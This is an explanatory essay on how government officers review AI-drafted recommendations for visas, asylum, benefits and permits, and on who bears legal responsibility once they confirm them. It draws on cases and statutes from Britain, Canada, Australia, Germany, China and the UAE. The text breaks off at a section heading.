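# Human review of AI recommendations in government decisions, and who is legally responsible for them

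## What it means to put an officer between an AI recommendation and a decision

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system examines a case and proposes an outcome, and a government official then accepts or changes it. Public authorities already use AI at some stage of decisions about visas, asylum and welfare benefits, and some plan to use it for building permits. This arrangement raises the practical question of whether the official catches the system's mistakes, and the legal question of who is responsible for those that get through.

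In a typical case, a person applies to a public authority, meaning the ministry, agency or council with the legal power to decide. An AI system reads the form and the attached documents, compares them with the rules and shows an official a proposed outcome, such as "Suggest Reject", with a few lines of reasons. This proposal is a draft recommendation, and it has no legal effect until an officer adopts it. The confirming officer looks at the recommendation, and at as much of the file as their time and habits allow, and either accepts it or departs from it, which is called an override. The decision then goes out in the officer's name or on their authority, and the applicant may never learn that software drafted it.

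Lawyers and engineers often call such an officer a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the phrase for anyone who takes part in one particular decision made together with an algorithm. When nobody reviews the individual decisions or oversees the process, the human is "off" the loop. They deliberately do not require the person in the loop to be effective because, they argue, lawmakers regularly place people in these processes without making sure that they can do the job. An officer who clicks "confirm" on everything therefore still counts. Data protection law applies a stricter test, which is whether the human involvement was meaningful.

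### From a summary to a decision

How much work is left for the officer depends on how much the software has already done. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible uses of AI in American unemployment insurance by their probable influence on the outcome. Adjudicators in that system mainly have to establish whether claimants earned enough to qualify and whether they lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Near the bottom of the scale, software turns scanned forms into readable text. Further up, it summarises documents, checks draft decisions for errors, groups cases to set the order in which adjudicators take them, or flags suspected fraud. At the second-highest level, it makes a preliminary decision on the merits, which a human adjudicator reviews, and at the highest it decides the claim by itself. For most purposes, four positions on this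 scale are enough: AI that summarises, AI that ranks or scores, AI that proposes an outcome, and AI that decides alone.

British asylum officers work from interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, has a tool that summarises them. In the pilot, officers with the tool got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists checked every summary before officers saw it and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The department says it designed the tool so that nobody could decide a claim with it alone. In *Asylum*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) said that the tool had gone into regular use that April and that officers must still read all the evidence before deciding.

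Summarizing still involves choosing what to leave out, though. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) objects that the tool generates new text instead of retrieving existing text, so it can omit a fact the officer needs. The duty to read everything would address this objection if officers always followed it, but that duty is somewhat at odds with a tool whose main appeal is faster reading.

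Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses software mainly to sort applications. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists tools that assign visitor visa applications to officers. It also lists tools that do more, such as software that approves eligibility for routine work permit extensions before an officer assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. The department's tools "don't refuse or recommend refusing applications", according to the Government of Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note, says the same of all its automated systems. The department's rule would therefore prohibit a "Suggest Reject" label but allow software to approve part of an application.

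One department can be at several points on the scale at once, and those points are harder to separate than they look. If software clears the easy cases, an officer who receives any other case already knows, before opening the file, that the software did not clear it. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study, supported by immigration lawyers' experience, that describes automated sorting as shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal.

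When an AI proposes an outcome, the officer starts from an answer and has to decide whether there is reason to disagree with it. That is a different mental task from working out what should happen, even when the file is the same. Without the officer, the decision is fully automated. Martin and colleagues cite a system in Michigan that falsely accused thousands of people on unemployment benefit of fraud. Some of them reported fines as high as $100,000.

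Sources use the term "automated decision-making" differently. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) uses it for digital technology that assists a decision, which covers nearly every level of automation. Others use it only for the highest levels.

### The far end: the United Arab Emirates and Dubai

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for the top of the scale. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the country's government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems carry out a chain of tasks on their own. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's executive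 committee, compared the technology to "having an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign", according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). His ministry was already running about 140 such assistants in May.

The programme has moved quickly since. Each ministry must form a team under its own minister, and the government will train 80,000 federal employees (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). At launch, the Dubai Media Office listed the first agents, which cover procurement, tax audit, "customer happiness" and technical support. On 25 November the Cabinet approved an overall strategy and a shared technical platform called FedAI (Al Bayan, *محمد بن راشد*, 2026). The strategy's target is to cut the time for government operations by at least half,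 and the government named its first 17 technology partners two days after the approval (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

It is harder to tell how many decisions about individual people will be made with no official involved. The prime minister spoke of models that act "without human intervention", but the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" from Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister in charge of the programme's strategy and governance. The Week's *Human-centric AI* also describes a model in which officials keep their judgment over "consequential matters", though it concedes that it becomes hard to determine who is accountable when an agent acts across several systems. The 50 per cent target counts services and operations, so the government could meet it and still have an official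 sign every refusal. But the prime minister also said that ministers' performance ratings would depend partly on how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them little reason to add slow human checks.

Dubai's plan for building permits is much less ambiguous. The municipality intends to have an AI agent read the drawings for private and investment villas and check them against the Dubai Building Code, including structural safety and the electrical and plumbing systems. The agent would then issue the permit "automatically and without human intervention", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai redefines the future of building permits with an AI system*. Staff would look only at exceptional cases, and permits would take minutes instead of days. The 26-week schedule starts with development and testing, followed by a pilot with selected engineering firms and then a rollout to all villa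 applications that engineering firms submit. Building codes consist largely of measurable requirements, which probably makes permits better suited to automation than, say, an asylum claim that depends on whether the officer believes the applicant.

### Why governments keep an officer in the process

Software that can recommend a decision can usually also issue it, but the statute is often a reason to keep an officer involved. Statutes commonly give the power to decide to a minister or "an authorised officer", who must be satisfied of certain facts before granting or refusing something, and it is unclear whether a machine can be satisfied of anything. SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales, the official body that proposes law reform there, regards it as an unanswered question whether a public body may lawfully use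 an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. An authority avoids that question by having an officer make the final decision.

Governments also want somebody to catch errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* arose from a complaint by an Australian visa applicant, "Mr D", about the handling of protection visas for himself and his family. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, told them to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to be ready to check it when a serious question arises.

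An officer who checks an AI recommendation has already seen the machine's answer, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Automation bias differs from ordinary trust, so an officer who accepts a correct recommendation, or a wrong one that nothing in the file contradicts, does not show it. Martin and colleagues, who otherwise favor AI in benefit offices, warn agencies to guard against this bias by evaluating the software and the staff together.

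The override rate is the share of draft recommendations that officers override, and the catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they correct. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse, of which 50 are wrong. Officers override 60, but only 10 of those were wrong. The catch rate is therefore only 20 per cent (10 out of 50), although the override rate of 6 per cent could suggest that staff are alert. The other 50 overrides turned right answers into wrong ones, so the office ends up with 90 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if officers had confirmed every recommendation.

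An officer can be worth having for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Somebody who has been refused a visa or a benefit may want a person to explain why and to hear them out. Crootof and colleagues call these the justificatory and dignitary roles of a human in the loop, and list them beside the corrective role. They also list accountability, which can simply mean having someone to blame. In their example, Tesla's driving software switched itself off less than one second before a crash in sixteen known cases, leaving a human formally in control but unable to do anything. An officer with a minute for each file has more time, but may likewise be in control only formally.

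Human review can also make the use of AI more acceptable to the public. Canada's immigration department stresses that officers make every refusal, and the Emirati slogan puts the human first. Crootof and colleagues count over forty American government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Politicians can explain such a rule in one sentence, which is surely part of its appeal.

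Martin and colleagues argue against applying the same safeguards to every use of AI, partly because all-human processes often work badly. Before the pandemic, American states paid 97 per cent of unemployment claims on time; when applications surged, the figure fell below 60 per cent. In 2022 nearly half of the denials in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, rested on a human decision-maker's error or lacked proper notice. Martin and colleagues would match the level of scrutiny to how much the system decides by itself, and would have staff regularly check a random sample of its outputs. This is a fair argument against requiring full safeguards for a text scanner, but a weaker one against carefully checking proposed refusals, which rank second from the top on their own scale of how much the system decides.

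### Four senses of "legal responsibility"

When a confirmed decision turns out to be wrong, the question of who is responsible has at least four answers, and the law deals with them separately.

Attribution means identifying who legally made a decision. This may be the officer who approved the recommendation, the senior official or minister named in the statute, or the public authority as a body. It is not normally the software, because the law does not treat software as a person.

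Whether the decision stands depends on its validity, which people usually challenge through judicial review. The court examines whether the authority made the decision lawfully, which means that it had the power to do so, followed a fair procedure, considered what it had to consider and reasoned in a way that makes sense. The court does not consider whether it would have made the same decision. If the applicant wins, the court typically sets the decision aside and sends the case back, and the authority may lawfully refuse again with better reasons. The Law Commission of England and Wales considers judicial review poorly suited to decisions made with automated systems.

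Courts decide who pays for harm by awarding damages, money that one party must pay another to make up for a loss. An applicant who wins a judicial review does not usually receive damages. In many countries, the applicant needs a further ground to get them, such as negligence, and has to prove both the loss and its cause.

Finally, someone may be punished, either through discipline at work or criminal prosecution. Personal liability is an officer's own exposure to damages, discipline or prosecution, as distinct from the public authority's liability.

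Suppose a café owner asks a city council for a licence to put tables on the pavement. The statute gives the council's licensing director the power to decide, and she has authorised a junior officer to sign for her. The AI system misreads the expiry date on the café's insurance certificate and suggests rejection. The officer's supervisor has told staff to clear each file within a minute, against the council's written rules, and the officer confirms the rejection without opening the certificate. Depending on the country, the refusal may count in law as the director's decision, although she never saw it. A court may well set it aside because the council's own file contradicts it, and the council would then have to decide again. If the owner can recover a summer's lost takings at all, the money will most likely come from the council, which may try to get it back from the software supplier under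 their contract. The supervisor may be the only person disciplined, for breaking the written rules.

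## How a draft recommendation is made and confirmed

By the time a licensing officer opens the café owner's application, other people have already made many of the choices that lead to the refusal. They wrote the questions on the form, set the rule about insurance, and decided what the officer's screen would show first. In *The Computer Says So*, Schwarzmann (2024) compares British, Canadian and American immigration systems and proposes replacing the term "human in the loop" with "chain of decision-making", because people take part at every stage and not just at the end. The café's case is invented, but most of its steps have counterparts in systems that public authorities use or are testing.

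### From the application form to "Suggest Reject"

The owner applies in May 2026 for permission to put out tables from 1 June to 30 September. The council's online form asks for the number of tables, a plan of the pavement and a certificate of public liability insurance, which pays out if, for example, a passer-by trips over a chair. The form limits what the council can find out. If it has no comments box, the owner cannot explain that the insurer has changed the layout of its certificates. The owner may also upload a blurred photo, or only one page of two, and the software will treat it as the complete evidence.

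Next, the software turns the documents into data. The certificate shows that cover began on 1 March 2026 and ends on 28 February 2027, but the software enters 1 March 2026 as the expiry date. A test for garbled text would miss this error, because the software read every character correctly and put the date in the wrong field.

A British pilot for planning applications has a similar step. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes software that fills in fields such as title, date and scale from uploaded documents, inside the program that planning officers already use. The officer checks each field, corrects it if necessary and saves the record. Before the pilot began at four councils, the developers ran a controlled test on 440 documents from two councils. The software's F1 scores, out of a maximum of 1, were 0.84 for titles and 0.88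 for dates. F1 combines the share of correct entries the software found with the share of its entries that were correct.

Those are respectable scores for software that saves typing, but I would be less comfortable basing a refusal on them, since errors accumulate over a form. If a program reads each field correctly 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one field on about one in four ten-field forms.

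The café's data now goes through a rule check. The council requires insurance to last until the final day of the licence, and 1 March comes before 30 September, so the application fails. The rule is sensible and the computer applies it correctly, but the date it uses is wrong. The planning software similarly checks that site plans have a north arrow and an accepted scale, such as 1:1250. An AI model looks for these on the drawing, and ordinary code then tests what the model found. Anyone can inspect such code, which is an advantage, but the code cannot detect what the model missed.

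Some systems could use a model's score instead of a rule. A model trained on past applications might give the café a risk score of 0.62 in a system that suggests rejection above 0.60. Somebody chose that threshold, perhaps to keep the number of refusals manageable, and the system would have suggested approving a café that scored 0.59. An officer who sees only the word "Reject" cannot tell that the case was close. The model may also have learned the mistakes officers made on the earlier applications.

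The system then produces its draft: "Suggest Reject. The applicant's public liability insurance expired on 1 March 2026." Because a rule led to this outcome, the sentence correctly explains why the software suggested rejection, even though the café's insurance did not expire on that date. If a language model instead chooses the outcome directly from the file, it may give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached that outcome. The draft is also one-sided because it does not mention that the council licensed the same tables last year with the same insurer, which might have made the officer question the date.

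### The officer's screen

The officer sees the draft at the top of the screen, with a confidence figure of 96 per cent beside the expiry date. To see the certificate, the officer has to open a link. The system highlights the "Confirm" button by default, so pressing Enter accepts the draft. To reject it, the officer has to open a menu and select "Override".

When the button that confirms a draft recommendation is highlighted by default, an officer can accept the draft by pressing Enter. An officer who is tired or unsure needs a reason to choose anything else, but can accept without one. The highlighted button also looks like the council's view of the normal answer, which matters to a junior officer who has been in the job for a month.

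The order in which an officer reads the evidence changes what they look for. An officer who opens the certificate first will look for the date the cover ends, but one who has just read in the draft that it expired on 1 March will look for "1 March", find it near the top of the page and stop. This feels like a proper check, and the officer could honestly say later that they had compared the draft with the document.

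The 96 per cent is also easy to misunderstand. It may describe the model's confidence in the characters it read, while the officer takes it as the probability that the application should fail. In the planning pilot, officers see a confidence score, generated by the AI model itself, beside each piece of personal information that the software proposes to black out. Such scores are useful only if they match the results, so that about 96 of every 100 items scored at 96 per cent are right. Malmqvist and Barber also prioritise cases in which the model is uncertain for extra human review. That is a reasonable use of scarce time, but it directs attention away from confident mistakes, such as the café's date.

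Overriding a draft refusal takes more work than confirming it. To confirm, the officer presses one key and the system generates the letter. To override, the officer has to open the menu, choose a reason code, write an explanation and perhaps wait for a supervisor. Suppose this takes six minutes, and the supervisor expects 60 files an hour. If three of the 60 drafts are wrong, overriding them takes 18 minutes and leaves about 44 seconds for each of the other 57 files. The officer therefore loses time on every mistake they catch, while the ones they miss take no extra time that day.

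There is a decent argument for requiring officers to explain in writing why they depart from the draft. The explanation can help a supervisor notice an override made as a favour to a friend, and help developers find where the software fails. But a confirmation can also be careless or biased, and an office that requires reasons only for overrides will learn very little about why officers confirm the other drafts.

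The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends actions to immigration enforcement staff, to save them from searching for the next suitable record or action themselves. The department told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain, that a "business rule" includes or excludes certain conditions to produce a recommendation about which immigration action staff might consider next. An officer who rejects a recommendation reportedly has to explain why in writing.

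That description doesn't specify what an officer must do to accept a proposal, and the comparison depends on this. If accepting takes only a click, the design pushes officers towards acceptance, as the café screen does. If accepting also requires a written reason, the effort is roughly equal and the complaint mostly no longer applies. Either way, the rules influence which cases staff look at, and requiring a written reason for rejecting a proposal has no effect on cases that never produced a proposal.

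In the controlled test of the planning software, people accepted 92 per cent of the suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. Either good suggestions or hurried checking would produce figures like these. The test also involved titles and dates, which take a few seconds to correct, so it provides little evidence of how readily an officer would overturn a proposed refusal.

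After the café officer presses Enter, the system copies the draft's reason into a refusal letter and sends it in the officer's name. The owner, who has the certificate, is the first person in the process likely to spot the mistake. If the reason given is that the insurance expired on 1 March, the owner can reply the same afternoon. If it is only that the application "did not meet the requirements", the mistake may go unnoticed until an appeal. The template may also include a standard sentence stating that the officer considered all the documents, which is untrue in this case.

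### Recommendations in Shenzhen and information for American veterans

Futian, a district of the Chinese city of Shenzhen, has a system similar to the café's. When a business wants to change its hygiene licence for public premises, AI agents download and check seven required documents, including identity papers and hygiene permits. They then give staff a review report with recommended conclusions, according to Wei (2026), in *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*. This preliminary check used to take staff up to a working day, but takes the agents minutes. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes the output as "audit opinions for personnel reference", which suggests it is formally advice. Futian also requires a human supervisor to answer for the AI.

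An officer who receives a report on seven documents must decide whether to reopen the documents. Reopening them every time would use up much of the working day that the agents saved, so the time saving depends partly on officers not doing it. The risk of not rechecking depends on how often the reports are wrong, and neither Wei nor China Daily gives an error rate or the share of conclusions that staff reject. Futian's officials say they will monitor performance and expand the system as it proves reliable.

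The agents can also correct their own errors during a task and store experience for later tasks. This may well make them better, but it could also mean that two identical applications, a month apart, get different recommendations even though no rule has changed. That would be awkward for an officer who has to explain the difference.

Robles (2026) reports in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace the people who process veterans' claims. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, said that some employees report that the claims technology produces incorrect information. Her account is second-hand and gives no count, so it is weak evidence of how often the tools fail, but it does show that keeping human processors does not answer every worry. Democrats were also concerned about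 staffing levels. The two concerns are connected, because wrong information does more damage when fewer people have time to compare it with the file.

### Summaries that propose nothing

The Home Office's asylum interview summaries do not recommend granting or refusing a claim, and the department treats this as a safeguard. But a summary can influence an officer in much the same way as the draft on the licensing screen, because it gives them a short account of the case before they have studied the evidence. Suppose a claimant says on page 12 of the transcript that the police arrested him in March, and explains on page 40 that he had confused two arrests. If the summary says he "gave inconsistent dates" and leaves out his explanation, the officer will read the transcript looking for signs that he is unreliable, even though the summary made no recommendation.

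The Home Office reported that its pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions. About the same share of decisions passed an internal quality check with the tool as without it, and none of the officers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced them. I find this less reassuring than it sounds, because specialists had removed the bad summaries before officers saw any, so the pilot did not test what happens when an officer receives a bad one. The evaluators also interviewed only 11 people, and people are not very good at noticing what has influenced them. The survey was small too, and the 23 per cent of respondents who were not fully confident in the summaries were six people out of 26.

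The pilot summaries also had no references showing where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left them out to keep the software simple, and some officers said this was why the summaries saved them little time. An officer who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, so questioning a sentence was again more work than accepting it.

Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes officers saved were minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is probably too strong, because the saving was 32 per cent, which implies that officers with the tool still spent about 49 minutes on a transcript, compared with 72 minutes without it. Officers can also read a long interview faster if they already know the outline of the story.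 But officers logged the times themselves, and the evaluation does not show which parts of the transcript they read faster.

Results have been worse since the rollout in April 2026. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, spent six months collecting ministers' answers and freedom of information responses, and published its findings in October as *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22 per cent failed the first assessment. In the pilot, the figure was 9 per cent.

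The disclosures that Illingworth cites support the headline figure, with some complications. They list 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 of the 203 summaries unexplained. Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags go to a second review, which 30 of 56 failed. If the second review is final, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15 per cent. The Open Rights Group gives both percentages, which are higher than the pilot's.

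The comparison with the pilot is rough because the tests differ. In September the Home Office said that a summary now fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The current test is therefore more lenient about omissions, at least on paper, and omissions are the errors an officer is least likely to notice.

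The Open Rights Group also says that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated in those months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries there were. The percentage comes from dividing the 203 checked by an estimate of about 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month. If the tool summarised only some of those cases, the true share of summaries checked is higher.

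I also think people can make too much of the 0.3 per cent. If the Home Office chose the 203 at random, they are enough to put the initial failure rate at roughly 17 to 28 per cent, almost regardless of whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000. The small share matters because nobody checked the other summaries. Unlike the pilot's, these go straight to officers, who have to notice for themselves that something is missing.

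In its reply, the Home Office mostly repeats that caseworkers decide and the tools only assist them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department also says that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations, but it does not dispute the 45 failures. The borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but has not confirmed that it will investigate.

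Two other checks are weaker than they might appear. Norris told Parliament that the department's quality assurance checks whether officers considered all the documents a claimant submitted, but Illingworth points out that it does not cover the summary itself. Officers can also report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If around 15 per cent of the summaries were unfit for use, officers either did not notice most of the bad ones or did not think them worth reporting.

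Outsiders have trouble checking this. In June the ICO's decision in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed the department to withhold material about its evaluation of the pilot, on the grounds that it concerned policy formulation and that some of it was provided in confidence. Claimants are in a worse position than the café owner, who at least gets a letter giving a reason. They may correct the interview record but do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it used AI.

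### What the log has to record

If the café owner complains six months later, the council will need to know what the officer saw and did. The case file alone will not be enough, because it contains a valid certificate and a letter saying that the certificate had expired. These are the entries that would explain the contradiction:

| Log entry | What it would contain in the café's case |
|---|---|
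| Application as received | The form, the plan and the certificate, each with a hash (a code that changes if anyone alters the file) |
| Extracted data | Expiry date "1 March 2026", its position on the certificate and the 96 per cent confidence figure |
| Software and rules | The version of the model, its instructions and the insurance rule in force that day |
| Draft recommendation | The exact words of "Suggest Reject" and the reason, before any edits |
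| Screen | The order of the items, the highlighted "Confirm" button and the link to the certificate |
| Officer's actions | The officer's name; opened the case at 10:14:05, did not open the certificate, confirmed at 10:14:36 |
| Officer's reasons | None, because the screen did not ask for any |
| Letter | The text that went to the owner, and any differences from the draft |

The British planning pilot already keeps part of this record. Its log covers every automated step, including retries after the model returns an invalid answer. Malmqvist and Barber describe how, when officers black out personal information, the log ties the software's suggestions to the officer's selections and to a hash of the final file, so nobody can change the record of what the officer chose unnoticed. But the entries would look the same whether the officer studied the page or clicked through it, so the log also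 needs to show which documents the officer opened.

The council has to save the draft when it is produced, because it may be impossible to recreate later. A language model can produce different text from the same file. Illingworth reconstructed the Home Office's unpublished instructions as best he could and ran them a hundred times on one interview, and the summaries varied. Agents like Futian's store experience as they work, so the log would also have to include what the agent had stored by the date of the draft.

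Logs of this kind monitor staff as well as software, and officers will adapt to them. Thirty-one seconds with the certificate closed is strong evidence that the café officer did not check it, but two minutes with it open would be much weaker evidence that the officer did. An officer who knows about the log can open every document without reading it, and an honest officer may still stop reading after finding "1 March" on the page.

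## Whose decision it is in law once the officer confirms

The café's officer confirmed the refusal after 31 seconds without opening the certificate, and the software supplied the reason in the letter. If the owner asks who refused the licence, the council will still answer that its licensing director did, through an officer she had authorised to sign for her. Its lawyers would argue roughly like this:

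1. The statute gives the power to grant or refuse licences to a particular person or office.
2. Software cannot hold that power unless a law provides for it.
3. An authorised officer who confirms a draft recommendation adopts it as their own conclusion.
4. The decision therefore belongs to the officer, or to the director or authority for whom the officer acts.

Because of this argument from adoption, public authorities can usually introduce drafting software without new legislation. In *Information Law and Automated Governance*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sales (2023) thought that legal power "may not be a significant issue" for systems that keep a human in the loop. The argument is mostly sound, but its weak point is the claim that a click amounts to adoption, because whether it does depends on what the officer was thinking.

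### The person who signs and the person who decides

When a statute gives someone a power, courts generally expect that person to exercise it. Applied literally, this would require the British home secretary to read every visa application. English law avoids this through the Carltona principle, from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 case about the requisition of a factory. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have functions "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". When an official decides on a minister's behalf, the decision is therefore "constitutionally the decision of the minister himself", in the words of a later Supreme Court judgment that Sales quotes.

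Carltona differs from delegation, in which the holder of a power passes it to somebody who then decides in their own right. An official acting under Carltona has no separate power and decides as the minister, so the person who signs the letter is often not the legal decision-maker. Somebody challenging a caseworker's refusal of their visa, for example, brings the case against the home secretary, who has probably never seen the application. The law allowed legal decision-makers not to see the file long before AI systems were used to draft decisions.

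The principle developed for ministers and their departments, and a council generally needs a statutory power to let its officers decide. If the licensing director in the café case had no power to let a junior officer sign for her, the refusal would be open to challenge even if the officer had checked every page. Ministers must also exercise some powers personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the secretary of state had not considered it himself.

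A government might try to extend Carltona to software by arguing that a minister who can decide through thousands of officials can also decide through a program. Sales makes the more limited suggestion that the case law on delegation may help courts to distinguish using technology to perform a function from "abdicating responsibility to that technology". One reason for caution is that an official who meets an unforeseen case can stop and ask a superior, whereas a program will do so only if somebody designed it to recognise such cases.

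### When a law lets the computer decide

When a statute requires an officer to make a decision, a tribunal may not accept one made by a computer. In *Khan Properties Ltd v HMRC* (2017), which Sales discusses, the British tax authority's computer had automatically issued a £100 fine for a late tax return. The tribunal concluded that this was not permissible because the tax statute required an officer to make the decision, even though deciding whether a return is late takes almost no judgement. It contrasted the Social Security Act 1998, which allows decisions to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Parliament changed the tax law in 2020, so the authority can now use a computer for anything one of its officers could do.

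That supports the claim that software needs a law behind it, but the claim can be disputed. An authority could argue that automation is incidental to a power it already has, or that courts should read an old statute in the light of new technology. Courts do read statutes that way, but within limits. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that "newspapers" in a tax statute did not include digital editions. *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) treats it as an open question whether administrative decisions require human thought at all.

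Australian practice is more explicit. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, advises departments that they need express legislative authority for a system to make a decision under an Act. It also counts systems that only recommend a decision as automated decision-making, but does not say they need the same authority. A department may therefore not need new legislation if an officer confirms the system's recommendation.

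Where Parliament does authorise a computer to decide, OPC expects the law to name a responsible person by position. The usual wording is that the computer's decision "is taken to be made by" that person, typically the minister or the head of the agency. This legal fiction is useful because it gives an unhappy applicant somebody to challenge. But attributing a decision to a person reveals little about human review, because a law can make a decision the agency head's own even when no human has seen the case.

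Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee, that by 2024 Australia had 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions. Parliament had added them one at a time, without consistent safeguards. In its guidance, OPC separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that involve judgement, such as whether to grant somebody a licence. It tells departments to take legal advice before automating anything that may involve judgement. In the café's case, the insurance date is objective, but the council may have to judge other things, such as whether tables would leave enough room for wheelchairs.

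Germany makes a similar distinction in a general statute. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, permits a fully automated administrative decision only if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice between lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment is latitude, subject to only limited court review, in applying an open-ended term such as a candidate's "suitability" for a post. Section 35a therefore rules out full automation where the law says a council "may" allow tables on the pavement, but a further law could permit it where the council must license everyone who meets a list of measurable conditions.

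Section 35a does not apply when an officer makes the decision with a machine's help. Because the section stops machines from making discretionary decisions on their own, an authority in a hurry has more reason to get an officer's confirmation, and to describe that confirmation as a decision even when it is a formality.

### Australia's disability scheme

Australia has taken the opposite approach to Germany's in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for about 774,000 people with disabilities. Parliament passed a law reforming the scheme on 19 August 2026, and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). As introduced, the Bill let the scheme's chief executive arrange for computers to make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, according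 to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let computers exercise discretion.

The government describes the change more modestly. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) refers to computer systems for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". The agency may well use the power this way at first, but the definition covers much more, and the Bill also let the minister add other provisions to the list for automation. Brennan and colleagues point out that every example of automation in the government's explanatory memorandum involved rejecting a claim.

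The Bill allowed the chief executive to replace a computer's decision with a better one, but the chief executive could not delegate this power and had no duty to consider requests to use it. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, with ordinary staff unable to fix errors they can see. The memorandum describes human oversight of the final decision as an appropriate check when a computer only makes a recommendation, but the Bill did not require staff to provide that oversight.

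In July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the government's list of the Senate's changes, contains nothing further on automation. The notice helps people find out that a computer will decide, but it does not enable anyone to correct the result.

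Australia still has no general law on the subject. In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded welfare repayments, recommended that the government consider one. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and was still considering a framework in August 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In mid-2026 the government asked the attorney-general to develop one, iTnews reports. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and create a fast right to review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

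### China's "supportive" models

China's national guidelines for large AI models in government, issued in October 2025, cover the software's role but do not address legal power. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tells departments to "implement the 'supportive' ('辅助型') positioning of AI large models". The Chinese term can also mean "auxiliary". The approved uses include software that reads project documents and provides "review opinions and suggestions", which is close to a draft recommendation.

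Departments using an auxiliary model are to "reasonably" adopt measures to prevent invented content and protect the government's credibility. The translation lists "manual review" as one option, alongside real-time controls on what a model generates and "cross-verification across multiple models", so the wording does not require a human to check each result.

The passage on responsibility is also narrow. Departments must set up "a safety and security responsibility system" that clarifies the duties of those who process data, train models and apply them. This could help establish who should have prevented a data leak, but it does not settle whose decision it is when an official accepts a refusal suggested by the model. The guidelines also describe themselves as a "basic reference" for departments. Futian's rule goes further by requiring a human supervisor to answer for each AI system, though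 answering for a system is not necessarily the same as making its decisions.

### Whether a click adopts the draft

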